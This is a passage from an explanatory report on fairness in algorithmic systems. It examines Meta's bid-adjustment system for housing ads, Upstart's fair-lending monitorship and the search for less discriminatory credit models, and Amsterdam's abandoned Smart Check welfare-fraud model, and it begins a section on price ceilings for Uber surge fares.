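These figures depend on an estimated baseline, because only Meta knows the real one. Imana and colleagues used the average delivery of the ads that ran with the VRS, which was 42% Black and 58% white. This is partly circular, since any set of ads will tend to lie close to its own average. However, the baseline is unlikely to be far wrong, because they also found that the people on their lists whom Meta had matched to accounts were 43% Black and 57% white.

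The two copies of each ad went to different people, so competition from other advertisers may have differed. Chance differences in competition are unlikely to explain a result that appeared in all 18 race comparisons. However, the housing label might also affect delivery in ways unrelated to the VRS, and the experiment cannot separate those effects from the effect of the VRS.

### Fewer people reached

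With the VRS, mean reach, the number of different people who saw an ad, fell by 9.82%, and the average cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. These are nearly the same finding, because with a fixed budget the fall in reach alone raises the cost per person by 10.9%. Advertisers pay the extra cost without seeing it, because Meta does not tell them how the VRS has changed their bids.

Requiring a balanced audience can reduce an ad's total reach even when it helps the underserved group. Suppose reaching one person costs 1 cent in group A and 2 cents in group B, and a $20 budget reaches 1,400 people in A and 300 in B. If the ad has to reach equal numbers, the same budget reaches about 667 people in each group. Total reach falls from 1,700 to 1,333, but group B gains 367 people.

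With levelling down, group B gains no viewers. Imana and colleagues looked for this in the six pairs for the hair product, which they expected Meta to show mostly to Black women. In four pairs, three comparing men and women and one comparing Black and white users, both groups lost exposure when the VRS was on. In another race comparison, one group lost many viewers and the other made no corresponding gain.

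This is evidence of levelling down in a live product, a problem that Mittelstadt and colleagues had illustrated mainly with an imagined screening system. But it comes from six pairs of $20 campaigns for one product, and chance may account for some of the losses, so it is a weak basis for judging how common levelling down is across Meta's housing ads. The VRS also took a few hours to start working, a large part of a one-day campaign, so its effect on reach could differ in campaigns that run for weeks.

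The settlement permits levelling down because its formula uses only each group's share of impressions. Against an even baseline, an ad with 600 impressions among men and 400 among women has a variance of 10%. If the ad instead had 300 impressions in each group, the variance would be zero, although women would have lost 100 impressions. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that the total number of impressions not fall, or making Meta bear part of the cost.

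### Job and credit ads

Meta extended the VRS to US job and credit ads in October 2023, although the settlement did not require it to. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad three times under each label and measured the share of impressions that went to Black users.

| Label on the ad | Share of impressions to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

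The housing label removed nearly all of the skew relative to the estimated baseline of 42%. The employment and credit labels removed about a quarter of it and left variance above 10%. Meta has no legal targets for these categories, which may explain the difference. The test covered only one ad, but the results were consistent across all three audiences. The test took place before January 2025, when Meta replaced the credit category with a broader one for financial products and services.

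In Europe, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminated by sex, and France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. Both cases followed test ads run by the campaign group Global Witness. Neither body can force Meta to change its system. In its published account of the VRS, Meta mentions only the United States and Canada.

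### What the metric leaves out

When impressions are counted, an ad can look balanced even if its audience is not. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times. Half the impressions go to each sex, so the variance from an even baseline is zero, although 100 times as many men as women saw the ad. They recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad, instead.

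Coverage has a different weakness, because it counts an ad with a thousand impressions the same as an ad with a million. The final target for race let 19% of larger ads exceed the 10% limit, and Meta could choose which ones.

Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could matter using about 33,000 US political ads, for which Meta publishes spending and audience data. The ads ran in 2024 and received 1.3 billion impressions in total. Exempting a random 19% of the ads would leave about 19% of impressions outside the limit, while exempting the largest 19% would leave out 78.9%. Under the stricter 5% limit, which 39% of ads could exceed, exempting the largest 39% would leave out 90.3% of impressions.

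Imana and colleagues present this as a loophole and do not claim that Meta used it. The estimate assumes that spending on housing ads is as concentrated as spending on political ads. Guidehouse could have settled the question, because its data included each ad's impression count. The researchers recommend that the reviewer compare the sizes of the ads that pass and fail, and that future settlements set separate coverage targets for small and large ads.

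The VRS also covers only sex and race. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) points out that it omits other protected traits, such as disability and national origin, as well as combinations of traits. Ignoring combinations allows what Kearns and colleagues called "fairness gerrymandering".

### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler way to balance an audience. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under the VRS. Because each campaign targeted only one group, the delivery system could not shift the budget towards the group most likely to click.

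In the vast majority of 36 comparisons using the same six ads, the split budget reached more Black users, more white users, more women and more men than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. The extra cost of the VRS therefore comes at least partly from its design, since another way of balancing spending did better on the same budget.

However, equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences. In the earlier example, spending $10 on each group would reach 1,000 people in A and 500 in B. That is 167 more people in total than if the same money were spent to reach equal numbers, but fewer in group B. Some of the advantage of splitting could come from this looser standard, but not all of it, because both the cheaper and the more expensive groups usually gained. Imana and colleagues list variance as a measure for this test but report results only for reach and cost, so readers cannot tell how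 closely the split campaigns would have met the settlement's limits.

An ordinary housing advertiser could not use this method, because Meta bars targeting by protected traits and most advertisers do not know the race of their audience. Meta would have to split the budget itself, using the estimates it already makes for the VRS. Each additional trait would multiply the number of campaigns. Two sexes and four racial categories would require eight campaigns, each with an eighth of the budget. Imana and colleagues offer the method as evidence that better designs exist, not as a finished replacement.

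### The end of court oversight

Under the settlement, Meta's obligations and the court's power to enforce them were due to end on 27 June 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists no filings between January 2023 and November 2025, so neither side had asked the court by then to extend the agreement or end it early. The government had promised not to sue over the same allegations while the agreement lasted. It can now sue over later conduct, although an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent.

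The label that activates the VRS remained in place after the deadline. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks company policies, recorded changes to only two of 39 sentences in Meta's rules for housing, employment and financial ads between 28 June and 1 August 2026. These records do not show whether Meta still adjusts the bids on housing ads or still aims for the settlement's targets.

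## Upstart's credit model and the price of fairer lending

US lenders have never had a numerical limit on disparity like the one Meta's settlement set on skew in its housing ads. For decades, regulators held that a lender should replace a model if another would serve its business needs with less disparity, but neither they nor the courts settled how much accuracy the lender had to give up. The most detailed public attempt to answer this concerns Upstart, whose software assesses applicants and sets interest rates for the banks and investors that fund its consumer loans.

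Upstart's model uses applicants' education as well as their credit records. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants from historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges paid more than similar applicants from elsewhere. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to have the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax test the model as an independent monitor. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, also required Upstart to research less discriminatory models.

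Before the monitor's tests began, Upstart changed how the model used education. It stopped grouping colleges by their entrants' average test scores and used graduates' incomes instead. It also rescaled those incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. If graduates of such colleges earn $40,000 on average and other graduates earn $50,000, the model treats a minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 like another college whose graduates earn $55,000, because both are 10% above their group's average. The monitor did not measure the effect of this change.

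### The adverse impact ratio

The monitor's main measure was the adverse impact ratio, which divides the protected group's approval rate by the comparison group's. If a lender approves 48% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.80. This is demographic parity expressed as a ratio. The ratio can make a disparity look small when a lender approves most applicants. Approval rates of 80% and 90% give a ratio of 0.89, although the lender rejects the first group twice as often.

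The second report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), treats a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to require a search for a better model. This threshold is stricter than the four-fifths rule for hiring, partly because a lender can adjust and retest an automated model more easily than a hiring process. It also prevents a trivial loss for one group from blocking a large gain for another. In the report's example, a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

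The ratio does not adjust for income or credit history. Relman Colfax left them out deliberately because, even when a criterion predicts repayment, another may predict it equally well with less disparity. A low ratio is therefore a reason to investigate but does not by itself prove a violation.

Only Black applicants had a ratio below 0.90. Differences in interest rates were too small to reach the monitor's threshold for concern. The two results are linked because the model turns its predictions of default and early repayment into an interest rate, and Upstart rejects an applicant whose rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum. A lender with a low maximum will tend to reject more people whom a lender with a high maximum would approve at high rates, so a higher maximum shifts the disparity from approvals to interest rates.

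### Searching for an alternative

The search is based on the legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. A court first asks whether the practice disproportionately harms a protected group, then whether it serves a legitimate business need. If it does both, the court asks whether another practice, called a less discriminatory alternative, would serve the same need with less disparity. A lender that keeps the original practice when such an alternative exists breaks the law.

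The monitor looked for alternatives mainly by dropping inputs. Twenty inputs allow about a million combinations, so it used an optimisation program to choose which to try. For each combination, it adjusted the training settings, retrained the model, and measured both accuracy and disparity. It then ran the promising models through Upstart's own pricing software. A developer can also keep every input and train the model repeatedly with different fairness weights. With either method, the developer compares the results on a trade-off curve.

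The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), focuses on two candidates. The error figures are in points on Upstart's confidential accuracy measure.

| Change from Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

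Models 2 and 4 both raised the ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants, and Model 4 brought every group to at least 0.90. Upstart would have gained from either model, since it earns a fee on each accepted loan. Its partners' profit per loan would have fallen by about 7% under Model 2 and 21% under Model 4.

These profit estimates probably exaggerate the cost. They assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, so they count every disagreement as a mistake by the alternative. They also leave out people whom the existing model would reject but who would have repaid. The benefit is harder to judge because the public reports omit the ratios themselves, so outsiders can't tell how many more Black applicants Model 2 would have approved.

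### When a loss of accuracy counts

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished. The firm instead asked Upstart to apply the same standard to later versions, but they could not agree on what it should be. A hypothetical example shows why they disagreed. A lender tries two models on 10,000 white and 10,000 Black applicants and measures each model's prediction error on five samples of past loans.

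| | Model A (existing) | Model B (alternative) |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Black applicants approved | 4,800 | 5,400 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Predicted defaults | 864 (8.0%) | 936 (8.2%) |
| Error in each sample | 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 | 985, 994, 1,006, 1,014, 1,026 |
| Average error | 1,000 | 1,005 |

The monitor would measure how uncertain Model A's average error is. The five errors have a standard deviation of 15.8, so the standard error of their average is 15.8/√5, or 7.1. By the monitor's reasoning, the lender has already accepted that Model A's error may be anywhere from about 993 to 1,007. Model B's average of 1,005 is within that range, so the lender should adopt Model B.

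Upstart would compare the models sample by sample. Model B's error is higher than Model A's by 5, 4, 6, 4 and 6 points, an average of 5 with a standard error of 0.45. Model B is reliably worse, so Upstart would keep Model A.

The methods disagree because some samples contain borrowers who are harder to predict, and both models do badly on them. Subtracting one model's error from the other's removes this shared variation, so Upstart's method is the better test of whether Model B is less accurate. But the monitor was asking whether the difference is large enough to matter to the business, and its range is an imperfect guide to that. With four times as many samples, the range would shrink to about 3.5 points either side and exclude Model B, although Model B would cost the lender as much as before. In the real case, the monitor calculated a range of 10 points from five samples and about 5 from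 fifteen, so Model 2's 4.8 points fell just inside the narrower range.

Upstart's method has the opposite weakness. With enough data, it will reject an alternative for any loss of accuracy, however small. Developers build the existing model to do well on the chosen accuracy measure, so most alternatives will do slightly worse on it. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), warns that under this rule a lender would rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and that even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing".

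Some lenders avoid the problem by deciding in advance how much accuracy they will give up. If they would keep using a model whose accuracy had fallen by 5% on new data, they also accept a 5% loss of accuracy from a fairer alternative. Upstart replied that it depends on outside capital, which is highly sensitive to accuracy. Its own practice partly supports this, because it will usually replace a model for an average gain of one point.

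The monitor also checked whether a measured loss of accuracy lasts. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better in two of five subsets. This suggests that a small loss in testing may nearly disappear in use. But the result covers a single quarter, and the monitor had used data that included that quarter to choose which inputs to drop, which may have helped the alternative.

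### What Upstart accepted

The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on the standard. Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. It also developed a search method based on adversarial training. Citing operating costs, it planned to use this method to reduce disparate impact only when a ratio fell below 0.80, and to keep a more traditional search for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90. Relman Colfax recommended using the new method, if it worked, whenever a ratio was below 0.90.

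In the joint announcement of the final report, Upstart (2024) maintained that its measures "achieve the same fairness objectives" as the monitor's. The monitor did not verify this, and the public reports contain no ratios from before and after the changes. The monitorship led to a more demanding testing procedure at Upstart, but there is no public evidence that more Black applicants received loans because of it.

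### Loans that borrowers cannot repay

A higher approval ratio can hurt the people it is meant to help if the new borrowers default. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled how a round of lending changes a group's average credit score. If repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, a loan raises the expected score only when the chance of default is below one-third.

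In the example above, Model B approves 600 more Black applicants and predicts 72 more defaults, a rate of 12%. Those borrowers' scores would rise by 48 points on average. If the lender then approved people with a 40% chance of default, those people's scores would fall by 15 points on average.

A lender that seeks only profit often stops well before the point where loans start to harm borrowers, because one default can wipe out the earnings from several repaid loans. Some additional lending therefore helps a group, but a fairness rule can push lending so far that it harms the group. Liu, Dean and colleagues proved that common fairness criteria can lower a group's average score in cases where seeking only profit would not. They also found that these criteria are more likely to help when the lender has underestimated the group's ability to repay.

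The monitor tested its alternatives for this risk. Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the existing model did at every level of risk. Model 4 missed more defaulters but wrongly flagged fewer reliable borrowers. The monitor counted the extra risky loans as a further reason against it. All three models predicted too many defaults among borrowers from 2017 and early 2018, which suggests that Upstart could have safely made somewhat more loans. However, these tests used only people Upstart had already approved, so they cannot show how well applicants rejected by the existing model would have repaid a loan.

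### A credit model with a fairness penalty

Removing inputs is a blunt way to reduce disparity, since an input may be useful for most applicants and unfair to a few. A penalty lets training reduce an input's influence without discarding it. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, added one to a credit model that combines a standard statistical formula, whose coefficients a lender can read, with a neural network that captures the remaining patterns. Training minimises

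L + λ·W

where L is the prediction loss and W is the Wasserstein distance between two groups' predicted risks. For groups of equal size, it is the average difference after sorting each group's scores. If one group's scores are 10%, 20% and 60% and the other's are 15%, 30% and 60%, the differences are 5, 10 and 0 points, so W is 5 points. The main version computes this distance separately for people who defaulted and people who repaid, then adds the two, which pushes the model towards equalised odds. Like Google's later penalty, it compares whole distributions, because lenders often change their approval thresholds.

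Medina-Olivares and colleagues tested the model, called findr, on eight public credit datasets. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. A penalty weight of 0.1 changed findr's AUC by at most 0.005 on seven datasets. On the eighth, a set of car loans, AUC fell from 0.641 to 0.611. A plain neural network with the same weight fell to 0.500 on the car loans, so the effect of a given λ on accuracy can depend heavily on the model.

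Stronger penalties reduce AUC further. At a weight of 1, findr's AUC fell to 0.513 on the car loans, and from 0.774 to 0.665 on credit-card records from Taiwan. The gap between groups in the Taiwanese data fell from about 0.08 to nearly zero at a weight of 2. The small losses in AUC at a weight of 0.1 are encouraging, but such a light penalty may leave much of a gap in place.

Whether fairness reduced accuracy sometimes depended on the measure. On PAKDD 2010, a dataset of 50,000 applications, a weight of 0.1 left findr's AUC unchanged at 0.587 and improved its mean squared error from 0.211 to 0.203. Forcing the gap close to zero there caused one of the largest increases in log loss, which penalises confident mistakes. A lender that judges alternatives by a single measure, as Upstart did, could therefore reject a model that does better on another.

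The protected group in all eight tests was people aged 25 or under, so the results don't show how much a similar penalty for race would reduce the model's performance. Age is also the only protected trait that US law allows a credit model to use as an input.

### Using race to choose a model

Group-specific thresholds did better in the comparisons on public datasets, but a US lender cannot set them by race. With narrow exceptions, using race to decide an application is intentional discrimination, known legally as disparate treatment, even if the purpose is to help a disadvantaged group. The same rule covers close proxies, which are inputs that predict repayment only or mainly because they reveal race. The monitor found no sign that any single input to Upstart's model was a close proxy, but its method could not detect proxies the model formed by combining inputs.

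Yet a lender cannot measure or reduce a racial disparity without information about race. The monitor used BISG estimates of race, as Meta did, but only to compare models. The selected model never receives an applicant's race and applies the same formula to everyone. A fairness penalty or adversarial training goes further by using racial labels to shape the formula directly. Critics argue that even choosing between finished models by their racial effects is a decision based on race.

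The closest Supreme Court precedent, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), concerns employment and gives each side some support. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion test because few minority candidates had scored high enough. The court ruled that this discriminated against the firefighters who had done well. It also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Choosing a model before scoring any applicants with it resembles designing a test, while withdrawing one because of its results is closer to what New Haven did.

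### The law in late 2026

Since the monitorship ended, the federal government has tried to end the duty to look for alternatives. The April 2025 executive order that gave disparate-impact cases low priority also directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance and regulations, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains. In credit, that meant changing Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and had recognised disparate impact since 1977.

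The CFPB proposed the change in November 2025 and published the final rule on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, through which lenders may openly direct credit to disadvantaged groups. Upstart had suggested such a program during the monitorship, with lower interest rates for applicants in certain census tracts, but the monitor and the advocacy groups declined to endorse it.

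Courts may still decide that the Act itself forbids disparate impact, regardless of the regulation. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360 reported that it was the second such suit (*CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

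The rule leaves the Fair Housing Act and state laws unchanged, as KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. A mortgage lender may therefore still have to consider less discriminatory models under federal law, while a lender offering only unsecured personal loans would be subject mainly to state law. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have particularly strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

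In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had scored applicants partly on the average loan default rate at their college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement required Earnest to test its models and oversee their use. The original complaint about Upstart also concerned judging applicants partly by where they had studied.

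In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids.

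## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and a correction that failed in live use

The city of Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, and released far more information about it than Upstart did about its credit model. Such openness is unusual. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of the systems that employment and welfare services use. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, examined Smart Check together with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law barred the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests on the real data and gave them totals for each group.

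The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. At the time, caseworkers read every application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city adviser in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), its aim was more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, because applicants who receive too much money have to pay it back.

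### The model and its training data

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how much each input adds to a score. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged case merited investigation, another investigated it and a third made the final decision.

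The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population, so most people in the training data had already aroused suspicion. The labels were also partly subjective, as the city admitted.

### Choosing what to equalise

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of people the model wrongly flags in a group divided by the group's size. The false positive rate divides the same number by the number of people in the group who did not merit investigation. Lighthouse Reports gives both for the original model, along with two other measures.

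| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures showed a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants. The last showed that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city rejected that last measure because it concerned the efficiency of the model's predictions more than the harm to vulnerable groups. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

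Equal false positive shares do not protect innocent people equally when groups have different proportions of cases worth investigating. Judging by the figures, investigators considered 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases worth investigating. If the false positive share had been 13.7% in both groups, the false positive rate would still have been 25.9% for Dutch applicants and 34.0% for non-Dutch applicants.

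### How reweighting works

The city first ran the model in May 2022, the same month in which it issued its own guidance on bias in AI, the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022). After finding a strong bias against people with a migration background, it tried reweighting, which makes some training examples count more than others. Training then minimises

Σ wᵢ·ℓ(yᵢ, fᵢ)

where ℓ is the loss on one case, yᵢ is the case's label, fᵢ is the model's score and wᵢ is the weight. A case with a weight of 1.6 counts as much as 1.6 identical cases. The objective has no separate penalty term and no λ, but the weights change which model has the lowest loss.

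*Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2012) gave the standard formula. For each combination of group and label, it takes the number of cases expected if group and label were unrelated and divides it by the actual number. In the invented data below, 600 of 1,000 cases are worth investigating, so 60% of each group's cases would be worth investigating if nationality and label were unrelated.

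| Group and label | Actual cases | Cases if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 300 | 360 | 1.2 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 100 | 160 | 1.6 |

Weighting changes the share of cases worth investigating from 50% to 60% in the Western group and from 75% to 60% in the non-Western group. An input that predicted the label only by revealing nationality then no longer lowers the loss, but an input that separates good applications from bad ones within each group still does. Amsterdam adjusted the weights of the same four combinations in the same directions.

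The formula equalises labels in past data but does not directly target the false positive share among new applicants, so the city had to measure whether the correction had worked.

### From the test to the pilot

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city also measured the caseworkers' own errors for comparison, which developers of such systems rarely do. In the pilot, in the spring and summer of 2023, the reweighted model scored nearly 1,600 live applications.

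| Who or what did the screening | Difference by nationality | Difference by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged more often |
| Original model, test | Non-Dutch applicants 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged; non-Western nearly twice as likely as Western | Men 14% more likely |
| Reweighted model, test | Almost none | Men still more likely |
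| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch applicants more likely | Women 22% more likely |

In the test, reweighting almost removed the gap it targeted. It also widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for nationality could leave unfairness in overlapping groups, such as migrant women.

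The measured bias therefore reversed direction between the test and the pilot, for both nationality and sex. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, calls the pilot's bias analysis inconclusive. Both can be true, because a small sample can show a gap in one direction when the true difference is zero or in the opposite direction.

Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. The 3.3-percentage-point gap would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, so chance could plausibly explain it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing.

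### Possible causes of the reversal

Reweighting is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. The city reweighted only by nationality, and men were still at a disadvantage when it tested the reweighted model, but in the pilot women were at a disadvantage instead. Either the pilot data differed from the test data in some other way, or chance affected the result.

A change in the data is the best-supported explanation for the excess of flags, which was one part of the failure. If half the training cases merit investigation but only 7% of live applications do, and cases of each kind otherwise look as they did in training, a score of 0.56 means a real probability of about 9% that an application merits investigation. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low. The city could have fixed the excess by raising the threshold, but a low threshold does not by itself explain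 why the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often.

A loss of predictive power might explain the pilot result. Suppose the reweighted model could no longer tell good applications from bad ones and flagged a random 40% of each group. In the earlier table, 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of the others had real problems. The model would therefore wrongly flag 21% of Dutch applicants and 16% of the others. This explanation fits the model's weaker performance in the pilot, but it is a conjecture, and Lighthouse Reports considers the cause of the decline hard to determine.

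Biased labels, which are also a problem in the COMPAS records, could distort all of these measurements by hiding wrongful flags on non-Dutch applicants. They could also have led the original model to score migrants too high. But they can explain a reversal only if the investigators or their standards changed between the test and the pilot, and there is no evidence of that.

The city also could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its later figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports still found the overall results much the same.

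### More investigations, but no better aim

In internal tests before the pilot, the model had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. In the pilot, according to Lighthouse Reports, investigations increased while the chance that a flagged application merited one barely changed. The model may therefore have found more problem cases, but only because it flagged more people. For example, if 45% of flags are correct, doubling the flags from 100 to 200 finds 90 problem cases instead of 45, but it also subjects 110 people to needless investigation instead of 55.

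On its research site, the city instead reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the summary gives no figures. The evidence for Lighthouse Reports' account is stronger because the newsroom published the totals behind its analysis, although those totals also came from the city. Neither comparison could test the model and caseworkers on the same applications because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

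In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, which the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the reporters that going back was also a choice with biased results. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but postponed it several times.

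### The welfare recipients' council

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives, had called for an end to the project in March 2022, before the first bias test. It objected on grounds independent of the model's error rate, arguing that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

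The city removed age and some other inputs but continued with the project. Reweighting could not have resolved the remaining objections, because even a model with equal error rates would have processed the same data for the same purpose. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, also considered the existing process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to address the cost of living, officials' distrust of welfare recipients and the paperwork recipients had to complete.

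Other recipients may be as hard to persuade. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* uses Smart Check as an example and describes a study of benefit recipients' trust in AI. A hypothetical right of appeal raised that trust only slightly and did not overcome their basic opposition. De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

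### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for welfare benefits as high-risk, so it would probably cover a model like Smart Check. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for possible bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. It does not set a maximum gap or specify a fairness measure. *Standardised bias?* explains that the Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards bodies.

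Amsterdam had done much of what Article 10 describes. The city looked for bias in its test data, found some and corrected it, but the results in live use were still disappointing. The Act's separate duty to monitor high-risk systems after release is therefore at least as relevant to this kind of failure as Article 10.

Article 4a of the EU AI Act also allows developers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, but only when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system.

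These duties do not yet apply to systems like Smart Check. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the Act's date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

prEN 18283, a draft standard on managing bias that the European Commission requested, is meant to supply the missing detail, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. The draft became available for comment in autumn 2026. The German standards body DIN's entry for the draft, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias from data or design choices.

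Even with a technical standard, developers may be unsure whether a system is lawful. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) finds that lawyers and data scientists often cannot tell how far statistical fairness measures match the legal test for discrimination.

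## Ride fares, insurance premiums and ceilings on algorithmic prices

A price ceiling is the simplest form of clipping. It is much easier to check than the fairness measures Amsterdam had to choose between, because anyone who knows the limit can see whether a price exceeds it. Predicting its effects is harder, since a lower price may reduce how much of a service is available. A company that sets its own limits can also set them in its own favour.

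### A cap below the balancing price

Uber calculates a base fare from a trip's distance and expected duration, then multiplies it by a surge multiplier. The multiplier rises above 1 when more people in an area want rides than drivers there can serve. According to Uber, the higher fare attracts drivers to the area and leads some riders to wait, until supply and demand balance again.

In *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, Castillo (2025) studied this system in Houston using Uber's own data from spring 2017. In the October 2020 draft, Castillo reports that Uber recalculated the multiplier every two minutes, separately for zones about 400 metres across, and that about 78% of people who opened the app saw a multiplier of 1. Higher multipliers were usually below 2 and rarely above 3.

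In a hypothetical example, the base fare after a concert is $10 and a multiplier of 3 would balance riders and drivers, but the city caps the multiplier at 2.

| | Multiplier of 3 | Cap at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fare | $30 | $20 |
| People who want a ride at that fare | 120 | 150 |
| Drivers available | 120 | 100 |
| Rides | 120 | 100 |
| People left without a ride | 0 | 50 |

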